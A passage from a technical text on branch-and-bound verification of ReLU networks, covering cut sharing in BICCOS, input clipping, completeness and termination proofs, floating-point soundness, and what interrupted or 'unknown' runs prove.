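Cuts pass information between branches, so the search order also matters when the property is true. BICCOS uses breadth-first search because subproblems near the root have few splits and so give cuts with few terms. Before the main search, it grows several shallow trees with different first splits for a few rounds and uses the cuts from each tree in all the others. It then continues with the tree it has expanded most often.

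The paper compares β-CROWN with a basic version of BICCOS without these extra trees. The table gives each method's average number of subproblems on the problems it proved by branching, and the share of all test images for which it proved robustness.

| Network | Subproblems: β-CROWN | BICCOS | Proved: β-CROWN | BICCOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR CNN-A-Adv | 63,810 | 18,614 | 45.5% | 47.5% |
| CIFAR CNN-A-Mix | 24,966 | 11,832 | 42.5% | 47.0% |
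| CIFAR CNN-A-Mix-4 | 1,566 | 26,609 | 51.0% | 55.0% |
| CIFAR CNN-B-Adv | 18,106 | 9,804 | 47.5% | 52.0% |
| MNIST CNN-A-Adv | 3,145 | 3,331 | 71.0% | 76.5% |

BICCOS proved more properties on every network. The subproblem counts are harder to interpret, because each method's average covers a different set of problems. On CNN-A-Mix-4 the average rose seventeenfold, but BICCOS also proved properties there that β-CROWN couldn't, and these probably need large search trees.

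### Clipping the input region

Zhou and colleagues instead use linear constraints to shrink the input region of a subproblem before bounding it again, a method that is now part of α,β-CROWN. The constraints come from work the verifier has already done. Some come from a linear lower bound on the output that failed to prove the property, which Koller and colleagues also use to shrink boxes. Others come from phase splits. If a split fixes z ≥ 0 and the verifier has a linear upper bound on z, that upper bound must also be at least zero.

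Relaxed clipping replaces the box with the smallest box that contains every input satisfying a constraint, using one formula per coordinate. Zhou and colleagues found that splitting before clipping works better. In the earlier example at c = 1.1, clipping with the constraint x1 + x2 ≥ 1.2 shrinks a quarter of the square from area 1 to 0.64. If the verifier first splits the quarter at x1 = 0.5, clipping reduces the left half to [0.2, 0.5] × [0.7, 1] and the right half to [0.5, 1] × [0.2, 1], for a total area of 0.49.

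After clipping, the verifier can update the bounds of all neurons by evaluating their stored linear bounds on the smaller box. In one of the paper's examples, with up to 1,600 unstable neurons, this takes 0.3 seconds per subproblem, while propagating the bounds again takes 10 seconds.

Relaxed clipping does not help when a constraint cuts off a corner of the input box without narrowing any input's range. In the child of g where t ≥ −0.5, each input can still take any value from −1 to 1, so the box stays the same and the plain neuron keeps its lower bound of −2. Complete clipping applies the constraint directly to the neuron's bound, with a multiplier β ≥ 0 of the kind β-CROWN uses. For the plain neuron, the bound becomes −2|1 − β| − β/2, which reaches its maximum of −0.5 at β = 1, where its slope changes. With one constraint and n inputs, the slope changes at no more than n points, so the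 method can find the maximum by sorting them, without gradient ascent. With several constraints, it improves one multiplier at a time. In the paper's comparison, this method took 0.0028 seconds per round, while Gurobi, limited to ten iterations, took 2.47 seconds for similar accuracy.

Computing these bounds for every neuron would still take too long on large networks, so complete clipping computes them only for the neurons with the highest BaBSR scores. The table gives the total subproblems and total time with input splitting on three competition benchmarks, counting only the properties each version proved.

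| Benchmark | No clipping | Split, then relaxed clipping | Complete clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyapunov conditions | 142.3 million, 115 s | 66.4 million, 98 s | 5.3 million, 84 s |
| ACAS Xu | 7.2 million, 281 s | 2.6 million, 150 s | 1.5 million, 169 s |
| NN4Sys | 4.4 million, 1,581 s | 2.3 million, 1,166 s | 2.1 million, 2,846 s |

On the Lyapunov benchmark, complete clipping removed 96 per cent of the subproblems, but each remaining one took about 20 times as long, so the total time fell by only 27 per cent. On NN4Sys, it removed slightly more subproblems than relaxed clipping but took more than twice as long. Complete clipping helps most on very hard problems. For one quadrotor controller, the search without clipping ran out of time after three days, while relaxed clipping finished in 58 hours and complete clipping in 22. On a version with a larger region, only complete clipping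 finished, in 29 hours.

### Memory and parallel speed

Clipping passes constraints only from a subproblem to its descendants, so different branches remain independent and a graphics processor can handle them in any order. But storing the resulting lower and upper bounds for all 6,244 ReLUs of the CIFAR-10 network Wide takes about 50 kilobytes per subproblem in single precision, or 50 gigabytes for a million open subproblems. A verifier that reuses the root's bounds for every subproblem needs to store little more than each subproblem's list of splits.

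A verifier can save memory by storing a single copy of the cuts that apply to every branch. BICCOS extends the bounding formula so that all subproblems use the same cuts, even after branching fixes the phases of some neurons in those cuts, because rewriting the cuts for each subproblem would take too long. Each subproblem still needs its own multiplier for every cut. On CNN-A-Adv for CIFAR, the full version of BICCOS used 507 cuts on average, so a batch of 1,024 subproblems has about 519,000 multipliers to optimise.

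Large batches also delay the benefit of a cut, because the processor bounds all the subproblems in a batch at the same time and a cut derived from one of them can only help in later batches. A tree of 10,000 subproblems that starts with a single root takes about 19 batches of up to 1,024, so a cut has few chances to prune anything. With smaller batches, each cut would help sooner, but much of the processor would be idle. Shortening the cuts also takes time, since each attempt requires another bound, and in its experiments BICCOS attempts this only in the first 40 rounds of the search. The breadth-first order uses more memory, because it keeps far more subproblems open than depth-first search does.

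## Completeness, termination and partial results

A verifier's completeness is a claim about every problem in a class, given unlimited time, so it needs a proof and cannot be shown by experiment. The proof for phase splits is quite different from the one for input splits.

### Why phase splits always finish

Suppose n neurons are unstable over the whole input region. Every other neuron stays stable on any part of the region, so the verifier only splits these n. Each split fixes one more of them, so no path in the tree has more than n splits. The tree therefore has at most 2ⁿ leaves and 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1 nodes, regardless of the branching heuristic or how loose the bounds are.

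It remains to show that the verifier can settle a leaf where all n phases are fixed. Each ReLU there is either h = z or h = 0, so f and all the pre-activations are linear functions of the input. If the region is a box, minimising f over the leaf is a linear program whose constraints are the limits of the box and one inequality per split neuron. The solver returns one of three results:

- The program has no solution. The leaf contains no inputs, and the verifier prunes it.
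- The minimum is positive. The property holds on the leaf, and the verifier prunes it.
- The minimum is zero or negative. The minimiser lies in the region and has exactly the phases that the leaf prescribes, so the real network outputs this minimum there. The minimiser is a counterexample.

The verifier therefore never has to return "unknown". At a leaf with no neuron left to split, the decision version of the algorithm must test the minimiser itself, because testing any other input might miss the counterexample.

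The guarantee alone is of little use on a real network. On the CIFAR-10 network Base, which has 3,172 ReLUs, β-CROWN with filtered smart branching processed about 1,760 branches per second, or 6.3 million in an hour. A full tree has 4.2 million nodes for 21 unstable neurons and 8.4 million for 22. At that rate, a verifier can finish within an hour on a problem with more than about 21 unstable neurons only by pruning. Wang and colleagues remark that in most real cases a run finishes or times out before it has split every unstable neuron.

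### Leaf bounds that ignore the phases

The proof requires the bound at a leaf to respect all the phase constraints, but some fast verifiers do not meet this condition. Xu and colleagues observe that earlier work usually took completeness for granted. This caused no problems while verifiers bounded leaves with linear programs, which include the constraints. Plain bound propagation drops the constraints, and Xu and colleagues prove that branch and bound is incomplete with such bounds.

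Their counterexample is f = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) for x between −1 and 1, with the property f ≥ 0. The output is always 0, so the property holds. The verifier treats the two ReLUs as separate neurons and splits both:

| First ReLU | Second ReLU | Formula for f | Inputs in the leaf | Bound without constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | 0 | x ≥ 0 | 0 |
| inactive | inactive | 0 | x ≤ 0 | 0 |
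| active | inactive | x | only x = 0 | −1 |
| inactive | active | −x | only x = 0 | −1 |

(Xu and colleagues define the inactive phase as x < 0, which makes the last two leaves empty.) The global lower bound is −1 and every neuron is split, so the verifier cannot branch further or decide whether the property holds, though it has not given a wrong answer.

Their remedy is to run a linear program on the leaves. They prove that branch and bound with bound propagation is complete if a linear program detects every infeasible leaf. But the proof assumes that bound propagation gives the exact minimum on every feasible leaf. This is false, because bound propagation minimises the leaf's formula over the whole box.

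The network g has such a leaf, with the shifted neuron active and the plain one inactive. The leaf passes a feasibility check, but without the constraints its bound is −1.1 instead of 0.4. The linear program must therefore also compute the minimum on feasible leaves. Xu and colleagues' verifier does this when it falls back on linear programs, so the gap in the proof doesn't affect the tool.

Ignoring the constraints doesn't always prevent a proof. The running example finishes with its usual seven nodes even without them.

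### What the multipliers change

β-CROWN puts the constraints back into bound propagation through multipliers. Wang and colleagues prove that this makes branch and bound complete without any linear-programming solver. Once every phase is fixed, no lower slopes or intermediate bounds remain to optimise, and the bound is a concave function of the multipliers alone. Such a function has no local maxima other than the global one, so gradient ascent with suitable steps converges to the best bound. That bound equals the linear program's optimum, which is the true minimum on such a leaf. On an empty leaf it grows until the verifier can discard the leaf.

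In the last leaf of the table, f = −x, and the constraints are x ≤ 0 for the first neuron and x ≥ 0 for the second. Adding β₁x and subtracting β₂x gives

f ≥ (β₁ − β₂ − 1)x ≥ −|β₁ − β₂ − 1|.

At β₁ = 1 and β₂ = 0 the bound is 0, which proves f ≥ 0 on the leaf.

The completeness proof relies on running the ascent until it converges, but the verifier normally stops earlier. Wang and colleagues take 20 steps, with a step size for the multipliers that starts at 0.05 and shrinks by 2 per cent each time. Starting from zero, β₁ would reach only about 0.8, which leaves a bound of about −0.2. In the middle of the tree, this only leads to an extra split. At a leaf with every phase fixed, the verifier has to keep optimising. Wang and colleagues propose using a line search there to adjust the length of each step.

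A linear program returns both the minimum and a point that attains it, which is a counterexample if the property is false. The multipliers give only the minimum. At β₁ = 1 the function to minimise is constant, so every point of the interval minimises it, including points outside the leaf. A verifier that relies on multipliers may therefore need extra work to find a counterexample when the minimum is negative.

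### Input splits and the margin

Input splitting has no last level, since any box can be halved again. Whether the search ends depends on how fast the bounds improve.

Suppose the lower bound on a box with longest side s is at most E(s) below the true minimum, and E(s) shrinks to zero with s. The triangle relaxation meets this condition because its triangles shrink with the box. If the property being verified holds with margin m, the verifier prunes every box for which E(s) < m. The tree can't grow past the level where all boxes are that small, so the search ends.

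If the minimum is below zero, the property is false, and the output is also negative at every input close enough to the minimiser. Once the box around the minimiser is small enough, any input the verifier tests inside it is a counterexample.

Both arguments hold only if the splitting rule keeps cutting every coordinate that matters. The network q from the section on input splits has all its relaxation error in x2. A rule that cut only x1 would always leave a box at x1 = −1 with a bound of −0.15. Cutting the longest edge avoids this.

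Search order also matters when the property is false. A box can contain an input where f is exactly zero but none where f is negative, and such a box may stay open however small it gets. Depth-first search can keep splitting such boxes indefinitely and never reach a counterexample elsewhere in the tree. Breadth-first search eventually reaches every box. Best-first search also avoids getting stuck, because the lower bounds of these boxes rise towards zero as they shrink, while the box containing the true minimum always has a bound at or below that minimum, which is negative.

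Neither argument covers a minimum of exactly zero.

### The running example at c = 1

At c = 1 the running example is zero along the whole edge of the square and positive inside, so f ≥ 0 holds with a margin of zero. Phase splits prove this with seven nodes, because all four leaves have a bound of exactly c − 1 = 0 and the property only requires a bound of at least zero.

With input splits, the corner cells of side s have the bound −s/2, which is negative at every size. Halving s halves the bound's distance to zero but leaves four corner cells open, so the search never ends even though the verifier makes steady progress.

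Cutting elsewhere wouldn't help, because the relaxation is loose on any box that a diagonal of the square passes through, and cuts parallel to the axes always leave such a box in the corner. In one dimension, whether the search ends can depend on where the midpoints fall. For f = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) on [−1, 1], the first cut is at x = 0, where both neurons change phase, and the search proves f ≥ 0 with three nodes. On [−1, 2], no midpoint is ever zero, so one interval always contains zero in its interior and the search never ends.

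Combining input splits with phase splits restores the guarantee, provided the verifier eventually splits on phases. Cutting the square into quarters takes seven nodes and leaves one unstable neuron in each quarter. Splitting that neuron by phase in each quarter adds eight nodes, all with a bound of zero, for a total of 15.

A trained network is unlikely to have a margin of exactly zero by chance, but some properties guarantee a zero margin at certain inputs. The Lyapunov condition has one at the equilibrium, and the difference between two runs of the same network is zero whenever their inputs are equal.

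### Completeness up to a tolerance

A verifier that splits only the input is still guaranteed to terminate if a slightly weaker result is acceptable. It uses a tolerance δ > 0 and prunes a part as soon as its lower bound exceeds −δ. It then ends with either a proof that f > −δ everywhere or an input where f ≤ 0. If the minimum of f is above zero, the weaker property holds with a margin of more than δ, and the search proves it. If the minimum is −δ or less, the search finds a counterexample. For a minimum in between, both answers are correct, and the verifier may return either.

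At c = 1 and δ = 0.001, branch and bound takes 215 nodes on the running example and correctly concludes that f stays above −0.001, but this doesn't prove that f ≥ 0.

Bunel and colleagues' optimisation version has a similar tolerance, so it can stop before determining the sign of the minimum.

For networks with smooth activations such as the sine or the sigmoid, verifiers can often guarantee results only to within a tolerance. Unlike a ReLU, which becomes linear once its phase is fixed, these functions stay nonlinear after any finite number of cuts. Wang and colleagues therefore say that branch and bound still works for such functions but that completeness is difficult to guarantee.

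### What an interrupted run proves

A run that stops before the list of open subproblems is empty has still computed valid bounds for all of them. Every input lies in some leaf of the current tree, so f is never below the smallest leaf bound. The table follows the input-split tree at c = 1.1, where the true minimum is 0.1, through each completed level:

| Bounds computed | Global lower bound | Share of the square proved |
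|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.900 | 0% |
| 3 | −0.567 | 0% |
| 7 | −0.400 | 0% |
| 15 | −0.233 | 0% |
| 31 | −0.150 | 75% |
| 39 | −0.067 | 87.5% |
| 47 | −0.025 | 93.75% |
| 55 | 0.017 | 100% |

With phase splits, the global lower bound is −0.9 at the root and after three nodes. After five nodes, the verifier has proved the property on one side of the line x1 + x2 = 0, which is half the square, but the bound is still −0.9 because the other half is open. After seven nodes, the bound rises to 0.1. Input splits give the better result if both runs stop after three nodes, but phase splits do if they stop after seven.

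If we stop the input-split run after 39 bounds, we have still proved that f > −0.07 on the whole square. If f is the distance between a controller's output and a safety limit, an overshoot of at most 0.07 may be acceptable, but if f is the difference between the scores of two labels, the bound doesn't rule out a wrong classification. The constant c only shifts f, so the same tree also proves f > 0 for every c above 1.167.

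The share already proved is a separate result that a user can check individual inputs against. After an interrupted phase-split run, the user can run the network on an input, read off the phases and look up whether they belong to a pruned leaf. A proved share of 87.5 per cent doesn't make a classifier 87.5 per cent safe, because an attacker can choose inputs from the part that is still open.

The algorithm removes a subproblem from the list before it bounds that subproblem's parts, so a program that stops between these steps must still include the removed subproblem's old bound when it computes the global lower bound. A verifier that only checks whether each relaxed problem allows an output of zero or below never computes the minimum, so it has no numerical bound to report.

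Search order affects what an interrupted run can report, though it makes no difference to a finished proof. To raise the global lower bound above some value b, the verifier must split every subproblem whose bound is b or lower. Best-first search splits those subproblems before any others, so it raises the bound above b with the fewest splits. Depth-first search may finish large parts of the tree while one unexplored branch from the first split keeps the global bound low.

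### β-CROWN as an incomplete verifier

Wang and colleagues deliberately stopped branch and bound after three minutes on two adversarially trained networks. They compared its global lower bound with the bound from SDP-FO, a semidefinite relaxation method that took 178 minutes on average. Branch and bound gave the tighter bound on all 100 test images.

β-CROWN proved robustness for a larger share of images than SDP-FO on all seven networks from the SDP-FO paper, by 1.9 to 27.1 percentage points. The next table shows a larger test with 1,000 images per network. Its last column is the share of images that an attack failed to break, which no sound verifier can exceed.

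| Network | CROWN | PRIMA | β-CROWN, stopped early | Not broken by attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 5 × 100 | 16.0% | 51.0% | 69.9% | 84.2% |
| MNIST, 8 × 100 | 18.2% | 42.8% | 62.0% | 82.0% |
| MNIST ConvSmall | 15.8% | 59.8% | 72.7% | 73.2% |
| MNIST ConvBig | 71.1% | 77.5% | 79.3% | 80.4% |
| CIFAR ConvSmall | 35.9% | 44.6% | 46.3% | 48.1% |
| CIFAR ConvBig | 42.1% | 48.3% | 51.6% | 55.0% |

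β-CROWN also took less time than PRIMA on all six networks, for example 15 seconds per image instead of 176 on CIFAR ConvBig. The PRIMA figures come from that tool's own paper, so the hardware may differ. PRIMA was faster on a few of the SDP-FO networks. On one of them it took 34 seconds and proved 37.5 per cent, while β-CROWN took 50 seconds and proved 41.5 per cent.

The interrupted search can use whatever time is available, whereas CROWN returns the same loose bound however long the user is willing to wait.

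### The algorithm and the program

All the guarantees above assume exact arithmetic. The proof for phase splits could still hold for a program, because stored weights are rational numbers and a solver can work with exact fractions. Most verifiers instead use floating-point arithmetic, which is much faster, and graphics processors usually work in single precision, which keeps about seven significant digits.

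That is too few when large terms cancel. Consider the sum

1000 + 0.00004 − 1000 − 0.00005 = −0.00001.

In single precision, the nearest number to 1000.00004 is about 1000.00006. A program that works from left to right therefore gets about +0.00001, so a verifier would prune a subproblem whose true bound is negative.

Branch and bound is particularly vulnerable to such errors because one wrongly verified leaf invalidates the proof, and a finished tree may contain many leaves whose bounds are barely above zero. This can happen even when the margin is large, since the algorithm stops splitting a subproblem as soon as its bound is positive. In the running example at c = 1.1, the margin is 0.1, but the weakest leaf has a bound of 0.017.

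A program can guard against this by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, or by pruning only when the bound exceeds a small positive threshold. Outward rounding makes the result sound, as does a threshold larger than the accumulated error. Either way, the program can no longer settle properties whose margin is smaller than the allowance for error. In the competition report by Kaulen and colleagues, PyRAT's team describe the tool as maintaining floating-point soundness and as complete for ReLU networks. At fixed precision, the completeness claim can only apply to the algorithm, not to the program.

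Linear-programming solvers usually accept a solution that violates a constraint by a tiny amount, such as one part in a million. If the violated constraint is a phase constraint, the solver can produce a false counterexample. Running the network on that input shows that the counterexample is false, but there is no comparably simple way to check for a false "verified" result.

The rules of the 2025 competition reflect this asymmetry. A correct answer earned 10 points and an incorrect one lost 150. Returning "unknown" scored zero, so it was the better choice when an answer had less than about a 94 per cent chance of being correct. The organisers generally didn't know the right answers in advance, so if tools disagreed, a claimed violation counted as wrong unless the tool supplied a valid counterexample.

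This procedure reliably catches a false "violated" but catches a false "holds" only if some tool finds a counterexample, so the true number of errors may be higher than the number recorded. *SoundnessBench* used hidden counterexamples to expose false proofs that an ordinary benchmark might have counted as correct.

Two correct implementations of the same network can disagree about whether an input is a counterexample when f is within rounding error of zero. At c = 1, for instance, the only counterexamples to f > 0 are inputs where f is exactly zero. Kaulen and colleagues report that, for some tools, the output listed with a counterexample was missing or differed from the one computed by onnxruntime, the software the organisers used for checking. They ignored the listed outputs and judged only the inputs.

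### What "unknown" means

A verifier that runs out of time returns "unknown", which means that some subproblem is still open and no input tested so far violates the property. The property may be true or false. A long run without a counterexample is weak evidence that it holds, particularly if the verifier has also run a strong attack. However, the open subproblems are those where the relaxation is loose or the output is close to zero, and any of them could contain a counterexample.

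β-CROWN stops at a time limit or when its list of open subproblems reaches a maximum length, which depends on the available memory. More time would not help a run that stops at the maximum length unless the verifier changed its search order or its bounds.

A user also cannot tell from a timeout whether the search would ever have ended. With input splitting, the search on the running example never finishes at c = 1, but it finishes after 215 nodes at c = 1.001. For about the first hundred nodes, the two runs look almost identical, with global lower bounds that differ by 0.001.

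Counting "unknown" results as "not robust" understates a network's robustness, and leaving them out of the total overstates it. Reporting a range avoids both errors. On the MNIST network with eight layers of 100 neurons, the interrupted runs proved robustness for 62 per cent of the images and the attack found no counterexample for 82 per cent, so the true share is between 62 and 82 per cent.
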